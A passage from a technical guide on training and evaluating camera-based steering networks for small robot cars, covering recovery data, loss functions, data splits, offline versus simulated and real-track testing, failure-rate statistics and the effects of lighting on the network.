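A builder can also get off-centre images without letting a poor network drive. DAVE-2 used three forward-facing cameras for this. A camera mounted 5 cm to the left of the middle records what the central camera would record if the car were 5 cm too far left. The driver's steering angle is wrong for that picture, so the builder has to add a correction to the right.

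The formula for the steering tolerance also gives the size of the correction. For the 1:16 car at 1.4 m/s, moving 5 cm sideways in one second takes a steering change of 2 × 0.174 × 0.05 / 1.4² = 0.0089 radians, or about half a degree. Moving the same distance in half a second takes 2 degrees, so choosing a shorter time trains the network to correct more sharply. The car is still angled across the centre when it gets there, so the training set also needs views with heading errors, labelled with steering that straightens the car.

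Software can imitate a camera shifted sideways, but it has to move nearby floor further across the image than distant floor. For a 224-pixel image from a 120-degree lens, ignoring distortion, moving the camera 5 cm shifts the floor by about 11 pixels at a distance of 30 cm and 3 pixels at 1 m. Sliding the whole picture by one amount is closer to turning the camera than to moving it. If the label is a path point, the builder moves it using the same geometry, because the target stays at the same place on the floor.

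Recording recoveries requires no geometry. With recording off, the driver puts the car near the edge, then turns recording on and steers back. Recording the drift towards the edge would train the network to drift too. Donkey Car can be set to record only while the throttle is on, so the driver can lift the car into position without recording. Pressing the button that erases the last five seconds removes 7 m of driving at 1.4 m/s. If the driver ran wide and then corrected, this erases the recovery along with the mistake.

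The advice to drive consistently makes sense for the steering labels, because similar pictures should have similar steering values. But applying it to the car's position produces the narrow set of views that Ross and colleagues found unhelpful.

Recovery images can also make the car drive worse. Bäckman added a few pictures in which only a small part of the track was visible, with points far to the right so that the car would turn back. Afterwards the car sometimes swerved off the track from a good position. Bäckman had the impression that the long orange line on the right of the picture had become a signal to turn right, even when the left-hand line was also visible. With only about 100 images, a few extreme ones strongly affect training. Moving the robot outwards in small steps and taking several images at each would give the network examples of where the correct response changes.

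### The squared-error loss and forks

The mean squared error gives large errors extra weight. An image with an error of 0.4 counts as much as 16 images with an error of 0.1, so a few badly wrong labels can strongly affect what the network learns. On a mostly straight track, the average is also a poor measure of how well the network handles bends. Teti and colleagues, whose networks chose among separate actions, found that the most common confusion was outputting "forward" where the driver had turned left, which they attributed to the large number of "forward" images. Toromanoff and colleagues addressed the same imbalance by discarding some of the straight-ahead images.

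Squared error causes particular trouble at a fork because it trains the robot to drive between the branches. Suppose half the labels for nearly identical pictures put the path point at x = −0.4, on the left branch, and half put it at x = +0.4, on the right. If the network outputs −0.4, half the errors are zero and half are 0.8, so the average squared error is 0.32. If it outputs 0, every error is 0.4 and the average squared error is 0.16. This error is lowest when the output is the mean of the labels. If 70% of the labels are on the left branch, the mean is −0.16, which is still between the branches.

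More images of the same fork do not help. The builder can either label just one branch or give the network a command as a second input, as Couto and colleagues did. In Donkey Car's version of the second approach, the driver presses a button to select a state while recording. For a two-lane track, Donkey Car recommends spending a third of the driving in each lane and a third changing between them, with at least 50 lane changes and preferably 100. A network that scores separate steering bins can represent each branch as a peak, but small changes in the image may then make the network switch back and forth between them.

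A milder form of the same problem appears when drivers disagree. In the study by Teti and colleagues, several people drove and took some bends differently, so nearly identical images had different labels. A network trained with squared error would steer somewhere between the drivers, which is harmless if the average is also a good path.

### Mirrored images

Flipping an image left to right gives a second training example without further recording, provided the label changes to match. For a path point, x changes sign and y stays the same, so (0.25, −0.25) becomes (−0.25, −0.25). Steering angles, cross-track errors and heading errors all change sign. Flipping is especially useful when the recordings go round the track in one direction and most bends turn the same way.

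Mirroring works only if the track and the car are symmetrical. If a road has a yellow line on the left and a white one on the right, the mirrored picture shows them on the wrong sides. The car's trim can cause a less obvious error. If a car pulls to one side and the driver holds a steering value of 0.14 to go straight, the mirrored picture of straight driving has a label of −0.14. Training on both cancels the correction, and the car pulls to one side again. Bäckman's car needed an offset of the same size, but it was in the controller rather than the labels, so mirroring could not have affected it.

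Teti and colleagues tried mirroring the images but abandoned it because the car then drove less smoothly and accurately. They drove and tested in one direction only, so half of the mirrored set showed views the car would rarely encounter. Mirroring is also not always necessary. Bäckman collected every image while driving clockwise, and the car drove anticlockwise on the same mat at the first attempt.

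Other alterations to the images, such as random brightness changes, aim at robustness to lighting.

### Keeping neighbouring frames together

Many builders shuffle their images and set aside a fifth for validation. With video, this makes the validation error misleadingly low. Only about 4% of validation frames (0.2 × 0.2) have both neighbouring frames in the validation set too. The other 96% have a near-copy in the training set, taken a twentieth of a second earlier or later, so a network could do well on them by memorising the recordings.

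The remedy is to keep whole laps or, better, whole recording sessions on one side of the split. Teti and colleagues took about 7,000 validation frames from a separate run and used the other 243,000 for training. Moraes and colleagues used an 80/20 split and kept each part consistent in time and place. Mirrored, shifted and noisy copies have to stay on the same side as the original image, and clicked images of the same spot also have to stay together.

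Error on a separate lap doesn't measure how well a network will drive in a different room, because the track, and usually the light, are the same as in training. It may not even predict which network drives best in the same room. In the racetrack comparison by Teti and colleagues, two designs with the same validation loss completed 50% and 95% of their laps.

### Choosing a network

JetBot's ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, but because it is pretrained, it can be trained for path following with a hundred images. Bäckman chose the same network for the JetRacer after a quick comparison with three other image-classification networks. DAVE-2-type networks are far smaller, with five convolutional layers followed by a few fully connected ones. They usually start from random weights, so they need thousands of images.

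In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues published three TEACar networks that show how size affects speed. All three are DAVE-2-type networks trained on the same 10,000 images.

| TEACar controller | Weights | Time on Donkey Car's Jetson Nano | Time on TEACar's Jetson Orin NX | Power on TEACar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 786,317 | 12.4 ms | 1.8 ms | 7.5 W |
| Medium | 1,680,775 | 14.7 ms | 1.9 ms | 7.5 W |
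| Large | 4,856,829 | 16.7 ms | 2.8 ms | 7.6 W |

The large network has six times as many weights as the small one but takes only 4.3 milliseconds longer to run on the older computer, in which time a robot moving at 1.4 m/s travels about 6 mm. Power use is nearly the same. The first fully connected layer holds about 90% of each network's weights. Cropping the image shrinks the grids that feed this layer, which removes weights without removing any layers. All three networks are fast enough for a camera running at 30 frames per second, but Zhang and colleagues measured only time and power, so the comparison does not show which steers best.

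Teti and colleagues trained seven network designs on the same images to drive a small tracked rover round an L-shaped foam racetrack measuring 3.56 by 2.34 m. The rover sent its pictures over Wi-Fi to a desktop computer, and the network chose whether to pivot left, pivot right, go forward or go backward. The training images had medium light. Each trained network then attempted 40 laps, ten from each of four starting places, half under bright light and half under dim light.

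AlexNet, a 2012 design with 73 million weights in this version, completed all 40 laps using single colour images. VGG-16, with 102 million weights, completed about 95% of its laps whether it received colour images, grey images or a stack of three grey frames from different moments. Most other designs did much worse with the stack. Teti and colleagues suggest that past frames increase the mismatch with the training data, because the car never repeats a recorded drive exactly. A network without convolutional layers did far worse than the rest, despite its 8 million weights.

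They then changed the track to an oval, rearranged the room, put objects on the track and switched to another rover of the same model. AlexNet completed 55% of its laps, VGG-16 45% and ResNet-26, a relative of ResNet-18 with 1.46 million weights, 25%. Chance could easily produce AlexNet's lead over VGG-16, which was only 22 laps to 18. The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a car that fails on 7% of laps would still complete 40 in a row about one time in twenty.

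These results are not evidence against JetBot's ResNet-18, because ResNet-26 started from random weights and had only an eighth as many weights as ResNet-18. They also don't show that larger networks drive better, since a network with two convolutional layers and 21.7 million weights drove worse than Inception-V3, which has 6.7 million. Using a desktop computer also hid how much slower larger networks run. VGG-16 needs nearly eight times as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet, a difference that would be noticeable on a Jetson Nano.

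Extra layers can make a network drive worse when it is trained on about 10,000 images. On a winding simulated track, Moraes and colleagues tested a network that takes in several frames at once. Removing one convolutional layer cut the average lap from 35.56 to 34.10 seconds, while adding one made the network overfit, so it fitted the training images but drove badly. Lap time is an incomplete measure, though, because their slower networks with a built-in memory stayed on the track for all 30 laps, while a faster network struggled to do so on several.

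With a hundred clicked images, it makes sense to start with the pretrained ResNet-18. A builder with 10,000 recorded images can first try a DAVE-2 network of under a million weights. Mathematical proofs about the output also take much less computation for small networks, so engineers sometimes train a small network to copy a large one.

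## Testing on recorded images, in simulation and on the real track

A builder who has trained several networks has to choose between them and decide whether any is fit to drive. An offline test on recorded images takes seconds and puts no car at risk. A closed-loop test, in a simulator or on the track, takes longer but shows where the network's steering takes the car.

### What an average error hides

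Suppose the 1:16 car drives at 1.4 m/s and records 20 frames a second. Network A steers 1 degree too far left in every frame. Network B alternates between steering 4 degrees too far left and 4 degrees too far right from one frame to the next. In an offline test, the mean absolute error is 1 degree for A and 4 degrees for B, and B's mean squared error is 16 times as large as A's.

The car uses up its 15.2 cm allowance in 1.24 seconds with network A, according to the steering tolerance formula. With network B, each leftward frame turns the car 1.6 degrees to the left and the next frame turns it back. The car points 0.8 degrees to the left on average, so it drifts sideways at about 2 cm per second. After 1.24 seconds it is 2.4 cm off centre, well inside its lane, even though network B had a much larger offline error than network A.

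Both networks are artificial, in that a real network's error changes as the car drifts. Recordings of good driving contain few images taken when the car is off-centre, so testing a network on them does not show whether it would steer the car back to the centre.

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) measured how well offline error predicts driving. The researchers trained 45 networks to steer a car in the CARLA simulator, varying the training data, number of layers and training method, and saved several versions of each network during training. Each version then attempted 25 trips in a town and weather absent from the training images. The table shows the correlation between offline error and the share of trips completed, for the half of the versions with the lower error. A value of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect relation.

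| Offline measure | Recorded images | Correlation with driving success |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | Front camera, normal driving | 0.39 |
| Mean squared error | Front camera, with disturbances added to the steering | 0.54 |
| Mean squared error | Front and side cameras | 0.77 |
| Mean absolute error | Front camera, normal driving | 0.61 |
| Share of images with an error above a set fraction of the correct angle | Front camera, normal driving | 0.64 |
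| Share of images put in the wrong class (left, straight or right) | Front camera, normal driving | 0.65 |

Adding side-camera images to the validation data helped most. These images resemble what a car sees after a mistake, so the network's error on them indicates whether it can recover. A builder who collects off-centre images for training can get the same benefit by reserving some whole runs for validation.

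Codevilla and colleagues also added up the signed errors over successive frames, so that alternating errors cancelled and a steady bias did not. This measure predicted driving no better than the plain absolute error, which does not fit the example of networks A and B. The reason may be that the summed measure is still an average over hours of driving, so one bad bend hardly changes it. Of two networks with similar offline errors, one completed most of its trips, while the other crashed on every one, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. The second network's output contained a large but short error in a bend. On an 11 m track, a builder can look for such errors by plotting the error along the whole lap and finding the worst second.

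The same experiments weakly suggest that training on absolute error works better than training on squared error. A network trained on absolute error completed 24 of 25 trips in the familiar town and 13 of 25 in the new one. Its counterpart trained on squared error completed 21 and 5. This is a single pair of networks, so some of the difference may be luck, but switching the loss takes only one line of code.

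### Passing offline and failing at the wheel

A builder usually needs a pass-or-fail result rather than a correlation. In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues tested two steering networks from a competition run by Udacity, an online school, each in 50 random road scenarios in a commercial simulator. A network passed the offline test if its mean error was below 2.5 degrees, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

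The verdicts differed in 22 scenarios for one network and 17 for the other. In all 39 cases, the network passed offline and then drove badly. In one scenario, the network's error stayed below 1 degree in every frame, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the centre of the lane. The generous 2.5-degree limit explains part of the difference, but Ul Haq and colleagues found that many differences remained when they halved it.

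No network failed offline and then drove well, but only 13 of the 100 closed-loop tests could have shown this, because the cars failed the other 87. The same group reached the same conclusion in a follow-up, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021). On this evidence, a large offline error is a good reason to reject a network, but a small one is not enough to accept it.

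More recent driving software has the same weakness. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gathered published results for systems that plan a path for a road car. For seven of them, the distance between the planned path and the recorded one did not predict how well the system drove in simulation. The system with the smallest distance had the second-worst driving score.

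A newer kind of offline score did much better. It checks whether the planned path would hit something, leave the road or make too little progress. It ranked eight systems in nearly the same order as their driving scores did (a rank correlation of 0.90). However, one very cautious system came third on the offline score but fifth in closed-loop driving, where the simulator penalises slowness. Eight systems are a small sample, but the idea suits a path follower too. A builder can convert steering errors into a short predicted path and check whether the car would stay in its lane, instead of averaging the errors. The steering tolerance does the same for a constant error.

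Even then, an offline test does not cover the whole robot. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, points out that closed-loop results also depend on the controller, and that offline error penalises good driving that differs from the recording. A small car might, for example, take a slightly wider line through a bend. The survey recommends backing any claim about a driving system with at least one test on recorded driving and one closed-loop test.

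### A small car and its digital twin

A simulator can test, without risking the car, how each steering command affects the next camera image, but its images and physics are approximations. The reality gap is the difference between a vehicle's behaviour in simulation and on the physical track. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) distinguish false confidence, where a vehicle passes in simulation but fails in reality, from false alarms, where it fails only in simulation. Of the 235 studies of the gap they reviewed, only eight reported pass/fail or takeover rates, and only nine used small vehicles.

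The gap can appear even in an offline test. Ul Haq and colleagues matched 92 simulated image sequences with stretches of real road video that needed similar steering. The errors on simulated and real images differed by 0.7 degrees on average for one network and 2.0 degrees for the other. They considered this close enough to use simulated images for testing. For the 1:16 car, a 2-degree difference would be larger than the whole steering tolerance.

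In 2021, Stocco and colleagues compared closed-loop driving in simulation and on a real track. They built a digital twin, or simulated copy, of their 1:16 Donkey Car and its track. They used a high-resolution photograph to recreate the track and matched the simulated camera's height, lens and frame rate to the real one. They used three network designs. DAVE-2 and a simple convolutional network called Epoch steer from single images, while Chauffeur also uses features from the previous 100 frames. For each design, they trained one network on 30 laps of manual driving on the real track and another on 30 laps in the simulator. All six networks then drove 50 laps without leaving the track.

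The physical car had no sensor for its position on the track, so Stocco and colleagues trained another network to estimate cross-track error from the camera image. The simulator supplied images with known positions, and an image-translation network made them look like photographs. To check the estimates, the team placed the car by hand at five distances across the track and recorded 6,638 images. The estimates were off by 2.3 cm on average, or about 15% of the 15.2 cm allowance. They are accurate enough to compare average driving, but not to decide whether a wheel touched the line.

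Over the 50 laps, the distributions of steering angles in simulation and on the real track were statistically indistinguishable. The distributions of cross-track error differed statistically, though the size of the difference was negligible for Epoch, small for DAVE-2 and large for Chauffeur. The physical car took a less smooth path, with sharper and more frequent corrections. Matching steering angles are poor evidence of matching paths, because any car that completes the same lap has to turn through the same bends and a distribution ignores the order of the steering commands. Comparing positions is therefore a better way to check a simulator against a real car.

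The researchers then distorted the camera images digitally while the car drove, using 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. With three designs, this gave 285 settings, and each had one lap in simulation and one on the track. Another 72 laps used distortions designed to fool the network, for a total of 642. In the 285 corruption settings, the severity scores compared as follows:

| Outcome | Settings | Share |
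|---|---|---|
| Equal severity | 165 | 58% |
| Worse on the real track | 76 | 27% |
| Worse in simulation | 44 | 15% |

At least half of the 165 matches were laps that failed in both settings, and a badly distorted image will make almost any car crash. There was also only one lap per setting, so a borderline car might have passed or failed by chance. The comparison used two networks of each design, one trained on photographs and one on simulated images, so it tests whether the whole process of training and driving in simulation imitates the real one. It does not show whether a network trained on real images would behave the same way in the simulator, which a builder needs to know before putting that network on a robot.

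### Using uncertainty to choose physical tests

Stocco and colleagues also looked for a way to run fewer tests on the real track. Of the laps with distorted images, 86 passed in simulation, but 25 of these failed on the real track, and in 21 of those failures the car never got back on the track. This 29% false-confidence rate was measured under harsh conditions, so it is a poor guide to ordinary laps, but it is a reason to repeat on the real track at least some of the laps that pass in simulation.

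To choose which simulated laps to repeat on the real track, the researchers measured the network's uncertainty in simulation with Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units and normally runs only during training. Here it stayed on while the car drove, and each image passed through the network 64 times. The outputs varied slightly, and the researchers used their variance as the measure of uncertainty. Their rule was to repeat a lap only if its average uncertainty was above the median for all simulated laps.

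| Uncertainty in simulation | Passed on the real track | Failed on the real track |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median (test physically) | 21 | 21 |
| Below the median (skip) | 40 | 4 |

The rule skips 44 of the 86 physical tests and finds 21 of the 25 failures. All four failures it misses are severe. Stocco and colleagues report that it misses just 5%, dividing the four misses by all 86 laps. Dividing by the 21 severe failures gives 19%, which is more useful for deciding whether to skip the tests. They also report saving about 13 hours, but at their estimate of five minutes per test, the 44 skipped tests would take under four hours.

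Cross-track error in simulation did not help in choosing tests, because a car that stayed near the centre of the simulated track was not noticeably safer on the real one. The median came from the same set of laps, so the rule may work less well on another track. Using uncertainty to order the tests is safer, because no test has to be cancelled. If the builder drives the most uncertain laps first, most failures should appear early.

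Builders can also test in a second simulator. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, tested three steering networks on automatically generated roads in two general-purpose simulators and counted a failure only when it occurred in both. Together, the simulators predicted failures in a digital twin of a 1:16 car better than either did alone. However, the comparison did not include the physical car, so it could not reveal errors shared by the twin and the simulators. Counting only shared failures also reduces false alarms but may miss more real failures. Before driving a physical car, a builder could reasonably investigate a failure that occurs in either simulator.

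### When the simulator gives the wrong verdict

In *Mind the Gap!*, the simulated pictures and the simulated mechanics changed together, so it was hard to tell which caused a disagreement. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, separated them. They trained one DAVE-2 network on 50 laps of real driving with a Donkey Car, which followed a track and steered around obstacles. They then tested this same network in four ways:

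- **Simulation:** the pictures and the car are both simulated.
- **Vehicle in the loop:** the physical car drives, but the network receives simulated pictures drawn from the car's tracked position.
- **Mixed reality:** the physical car drives with its own camera, and software adds simulated obstacles to the picture.
- **Real track:** the car, camera and obstacles are all physical.

The harder of two courses in the training room had one obstacle on a bend and another just after the bend. The researchers also ran tests in a second room, which had a different floor colour, a busier background, lane markings 3 cm wide instead of 10 cm, and no centre line. The table shows how many runs failed.

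| Test | Hard course, training room | New room |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 5 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| Vehicle in the loop | 5 of 5 | Not tested |
| Mixed reality | 0 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Real track | 0 of 5 | 3 of 3 |

Simulation overstated the risk of failure in the first room and understated it in the second, which is the more dangerous error. No fixed safety margin would correct both errors.

The vehicle-in-the-loop runs help explain the false alarm. The physical car replaced the simulated mechanics, but the network still drove off the track every time, so the pictures were the likely cause. The network had learned only from real photographs. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where identical images score 1, the simulated pictures scored 0.21 against the real ones and the mixed-reality pictures scored 0.93. On an easier course in the same room, the network passed every run even with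 simulated pictures. The unfamiliar images mattered only when the course left little room for error, so an easy course is a poor test of a simulator.

The result in the new room is harder to explain. The simulator reproduced the floor and lane markings, which the network handled, but did not reproduce the rest of the room faithfully. Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025) suggest that the simulator hid the visual changes that made the network fail in reality. They did not vary the background, light and floor separately, so the exact cause is unknown. Each test also had only three runs. If three of the six runs failed and the type of test made no difference, all three failures would still fall on the real track by chance one time in 20.

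Mixed reality matched the real outcome in both rooms, but much of that match is to be expected, because the car, track, light and camera are all real and only the obstacles are simulated. A robot following an empty path has no obstacles to simulate, so a mixed-reality test is simply a drive on the real track. The method could become useful for such robots if software drew the path onto the camera image, because a builder could then try new layouts on the real floor, in the real light, without printing or taping them. Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025) drew simulated lane lines over real ones and found average misalignments of 1 to 17 pixels, depending on the car's position and direction. They checked only the alignment of these lines, and the method needs the car's position at every moment, which they got from four motion-capture cameras.

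The simulated mechanics were also inaccurate. Given the same throttle commands, the simulated car travelled about 30% further than the real one. The real car's average turning radius was 1.79 m to the left and 1.14 m to the right, while the simulated car's was 0.98 m in both directions. A builder can find this kind of asymmetry in a few minutes by driving full circles in each direction and measuring them. In a closed loop, the network can partly correct for such errors, because when the car turns too little, the camera view soon changes and the network steers more.

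The researchers also tested a second driving system, which used a depth sensor and a separate path planner instead of a single network. On the hard course, it failed four of eight runs on the real track and none in simulation. When they gave the planner the true obstacle positions, it passed all eight runs in both settings. The simulated sensor's readings were too clean to reveal the fault. As with the taxiing aircraft, replacing one component's estimates with true values located the problem. This substitution is impossible in a network that goes straight from image to steering.

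The most useful record for a builder is a set of paired tests that run the same network with the same settings in simulation and on the track. Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting all four combinations of pass and fail, and separating routine scenarios from those close to the limit. If the network rarely passes in simulation but fails on the track, it is reasonable to use the simulator to screen similar settings. They also point out that repeating a simulation many times reduces random error but not errors in the simulation model.

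### How much a run of clean laps proves

Even on the real track, a run of clean laps may be weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If the car fails on any one lap with probability p, and laps are independent, the probability of 50 clean laps in a row is (1 − p)^50. This is 5% when p is 5.8%, and lower when p is higher. So 50 clean laps establish with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is at most 5.8% per lap.

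The last two columns of the table apply to the 11 m track at a steady 1.4 m/s.

| Clean laps in a row | Highest failure rate per lap (95% confidence) | Distance | Driving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 55 m | 39 seconds |
| 50 | 5.8% | 550 m | 6.5 minutes |
| 299 | 1% | 3.3 km | 39 minutes |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 33 km | 6.5 hours |

If the car completes many laps without failing, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of laps. A single failure raises it considerably. If the car fails once in 50 laps, the bound is 9.1%, although the observed rate is 2%.

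Tests of larger robots also often consist of only a few runs. *FlowRow* (2026) describes an orchard robot that navigates with depth images. The robot completed all three runs along a row, and three of the five runs that also required it to move from one row to another. Three successes in three runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%.

The calculation treats each lap as an independent trial, but consecutive laps under the same lamps are far from independent. If a patch of sunlight sends the car off the track at noon, it will probably do so on most noon laps and on no evening laps. Fifty clean evening laps therefore can't be used to estimate how often the car fails at noon. Stocco and colleagues found no statistical difference between each network's first 25 laps and its next 25. This shows that the cars drove consistently, but they may not do so in different light.

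Spreading the laps over different conditions makes them more informative. Suppose a builder drives five laps in each of ten sessions, chosen at random from the times and conditions in which the car will run, and every lap is clean. If laps in the same session always have the same outcome, the 50 laps count as only ten trials, and the bound is 26%. If all 50 laps are independent, the bound is 5.8%. The right figure is probably between the two. If outcomes within a session are always the same, the builder can lower the bound only by adding sessions, not by driving more laps in the same ten.

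Picking the best of several networks also makes a clean record less convincing. A network that fails on 5.8% of its laps has a 5% chance of completing 50 laps without a failure. If a builder tests ten such networks, the chance that at least one does so is 40%. The chosen network therefore needs a fresh set of laps before the builder quotes a failure rate. A network retrained after a failure also needs fresh laps, because a different network drove the earlier ones.

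A simulator can run 2,995 laps overnight, but the resulting 0.1% bound on the failure rate applies only to the simulated car. For the new room in Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025), more simulated laps might only have increased confidence in the wrong conclusion.

### Distance per intervention

For the many robots that do not drive in laps, a common measure is the distance travelled per human intervention. Engineers also use this measure for road vehicles, and PilotNet's 500 km between human takeovers is an example.

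*LeCropFollow* (2026) reports a field trial of a robot that drives between rows of corn 0.75 m apart. The researchers ran each of three navigation methods 12 times along 74.6 m of row in flowering corn. When the robot hit something, a person put it back in the middle of the row at the same spot, and the run continued. Each method therefore covered about 895 m however often it failed, which makes the methods easy to compare. If runs had ended at the first collision, a weak method would never have reached the later parts of the row.

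A robot that collided nine times in about 900 m would average about 100 m per collision. If collisions occur at random, the 95% confidence interval for that average runs from about 52 to 218 m, so another robot that averaged 150 m in the same trial would not be clearly better.

When there are no interventions, the rule of three applies again. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes an orchard robot that followed rows by camera for over 600 m without failing, after its builders finished tuning it. Dividing that distance by three gives an average of at least 200 m between failures, with 95% confidence. The same calculation gives about 180 m for 50 laps of the 11 m track without an intervention. Both figures assume that failures are equally likely everywhere along the route, which is rarely true. A car that follows every straight but fails at one bend in three can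 have a long average distance between failures because its route has few bends.

The result also depends on when the operator steps in and where they put the car back. An operator who lifts the car as it nears the line will record more interventions than one who waits for a crash. Putting the car back in the centre of the lane gives it a good starting position, and setting it down beyond the obstacle removes the difficulty. A builder can make the figures comparable by writing down a rule before testing, for example that the operator steps in as soon as a wheel crosses the line and puts the car back in the middle of the lane at that point. Recording where each intervention happens also helps show whether several failures had the same cause.

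All three methods in the corn trial did noticeably worse than in their original reports. *LeCropFollow* attributes this to rough ground and to leaves blocking the sensors late in the season, whereas earlier trials typically used flatter, more uniform fields. The distance per intervention measured in one season or classroom may therefore not apply to another.

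## What changes in lighting do to the network

Opening the blinds can change every pixel in a robot's camera image without changing the path or the correct steering angle. When Stocco and colleagues digitally altered the luminance of a physical 1:16 car's images, the DAVE-2 network completed only 1 of 15 settings, compared with 7 of 15 in simulation. A network small enough to work out by hand shows how this can happen.

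### Scaling and shifting the pixels

Many lighting changes roughly multiply every pixel value x by one number and add another:

x′ = ax + b

Halving the light gives a = 0.5. Stray light scattered inside the lens raises all the values, which gives a positive b.

Suppose an image has five pixels in a row, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The network has one layer, with weights of −15, −5, 0, 10 and 20 degrees, and adds a constant of −2. The floor has a value of 0.2 and the white line 0.8. With the line in the middle pixel, the weighted sum is 2 and the output is 0 degrees. With the line one pixel further right, the sum is 8 and the output is 6 degrees to the right.

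If c is the constant and W is the sum of the weights (here −2 and 10), a lighting change turns the output s into:

s′ = a(s − c) + bW + c

| Change | Line in the middle | Line to the right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0° | 6° right |
| Half the light (a = 0.5, b = 0) | 1° left | 2° right |
| Stray light (a = 1, b = 0.1) | 1° right | 7° right |
| Half the contrast, same floor brightness (a = 0.5, b = 0.1) | 0° | 3° right |

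In half the light, the network steers 1 degree left on a straight, which is two thirds of the 1:16 car's 1.5-degree steering tolerance. When the line is to the right, it steers only a third as much as it should, so the car would run wide in a bend. If the weights summed to zero and the constant were zero, stray light would have no effect and dimming would only weaken the steering. Training under one set of lamps does not favor such weights.

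In a larger network, the output can change more abruptly because each layer replaces negative values with zero. Suppose a unit measures the brightness difference across an edge, subtracts 0.3, and outputs the result if it is positive. If the difference at the edge of the white line is 0.6, the unit outputs 0.3. Halving the contrast reduces the difference to 0.3 and the output to zero, although a person can still see the line easily. ResNet-18's normalisation layers don't correct for this because, on the robot, they use averages fixed during training.

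### How the camera sets the brightness

Image brightness depends on the camera's settings as well as the light. The two main settings are exposure time, which is how long the sensor collects light, and gain, which multiplies the signal afterwards. The open-source camera software libcamera, which runs on the Raspberry Pi, has a control for each.

A long exposure blurs the picture when the car turns. In a 60 cm bend at 1.4 m/s, the 1:16 car turns about 4.5 degrees in 33 milliseconds, the longest exposure possible at 30 frames per second. With a 120-degree lens and an image 224 pixels wide, the middle of the picture smears by about 5 pixels. A 2 cm marking 60 cm away is only about 2 pixels wide, so it loses more than half its contrast and the car may steer too little. A 10-millisecond exposure reduces the smear to 1.5 pixels. But a shorter exposure needs more gain, which amplifies noise, so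 the image becomes grainy and the steering jitters from frame to frame.

White balance multiplies the red, green and blue values by separate factors so that white paper looks white under warm and cool lamps. If the factors are wrong, a grey floor looks orange or blue, and an orange line may stand out less. Automatic white balance can change the factors when a large coloured object comes into view, so a network that relies on colour may steer differently on the same stretch of track.

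Automatic exposure adjusts exposure time and gain to keep the picture at a target brightness. *JOCA* (2025), a study of camera design, compares its own method with a simple rule of this kind. The rule divides half of full brightness by the mean pixel value, then multiplies both exposure time and gain by the square root of the result. If the car drives into shade and the mean drops from 128 to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, the ratio is 4, so the rule doubles both settings and restores the brightness in one correction.

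The camera takes longer to correct the image when the car drives back into the light. The mean would be about 510, four times the target, but no pixel can exceed 255, so the rule computes a factor of a half instead of a quarter and needs a second correction. If each correction takes three frames to reach the picture, the car travels 14 cm before the image recovers on the way into the shade and 28 cm on the way out. Over those 28 cm the image is wholly or partly white, so the network has little information for steering. Many cameras adjust more gradually than this. A builder can measure the lag by switching on a lamp while recording and counting the frames until the brightness settles.

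Automatic exposure can also darken the path even when the light on it has not changed. If a bright window fills a quarter of the picture, the rule lowers the floor from 128 to about 85 to keep the same mean. In the five-pixel network, this makes the car steer 0.7 degrees left on a straight. Cropping the window out before the image reaches the network does not help if the camera set its exposure from the whole picture.

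Lamps on a 50 Hz mains supply brighten and dim 100 times a second, and those on a 60 Hz supply 120 times. Most small cameras read the picture row by row, so different rows record different moments in this cycle. This produces light and dark bands or a pulsing picture, which libcamera's *Add controls for AEC/AGC flicker avoidance* calls flicker. *Visible Light Communication using Led-Based AR Markers for Robot Localization* (2026) gives the height of each band as n/(2fT), where n is the number of rows and f is the blinking frequency. The paper calls T the exposure time, but the formula works only if T is the time the camera takes to read all the rows. With 480 rows, a blinking frequency of 100 Hz and a read time of 20 milliseconds, each band is 120 rows high.

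At 30 frames per second, the 100 Hz bands move between frames and repeat every third frame, so the steering may wobble but the errors largely cancel. The 120 Hz bands complete exactly four cycles per frame, so they stay in the same place and can cause a constant steering error, which is more dangerous than a wobble. An exposure of one full lamp cycle, 10 milliseconds at 100 Hz, removes the bands because every row collects the same amount of light. libcamera lets users set the flicker period to avoid.

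### Glare, reflections and shadows

When part of an image is too bright, its pixels reach the maximum value and the differences between them disappear, which photographers call clipping. If the light in the five-pixel example becomes five times as bright, both floor and line have the value 1, so no later processing can recover the line. The network then steers 8 degrees right wherever the line is.

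A glossy floor acts partly as a mirror, so the image contains a bright streak below each lamp or window. The streak can hide a white marking or look like one, and it moves with the robot. If the camera is 15 cm above the floor and the bright part of a window is 1 m above the floor and 4 m away, the reflection appears 52 cm ahead. After the robot has driven 1 m towards the window, the reflection is still 39 cm ahead. A network that treats the streak as a line can therefore keep steering towards the window.

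The edge of a shadow is a dark-to-light boundary, like the edge of a marking. If a shadow halves the brightness of the two right-hand pixels in the example, the network steers 3 degrees left although the line is in the middle. That is enough to take the 1:16 car to the edge of its lane within one metre of travel. Railings cause a different problem, because the strips of light between their shadows can look like painted lines.

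*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) tested seven networks that detect lane markings. The researchers trained them on 40,000 ordinary simulated images, then added shadows, reflections and road damage to the test images. The share of lane points that the networks located correctly fell by an average of 7.2 percentage points with shadows, 6.9 with reflections and 2.6 with road damage. On a stricter score, which counts a lane line only if more than 85% of its points are correct, the drop was slightly larger with reflections (13.4 points) than with shadows (12.8).

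### A benchmark of 32 image changes

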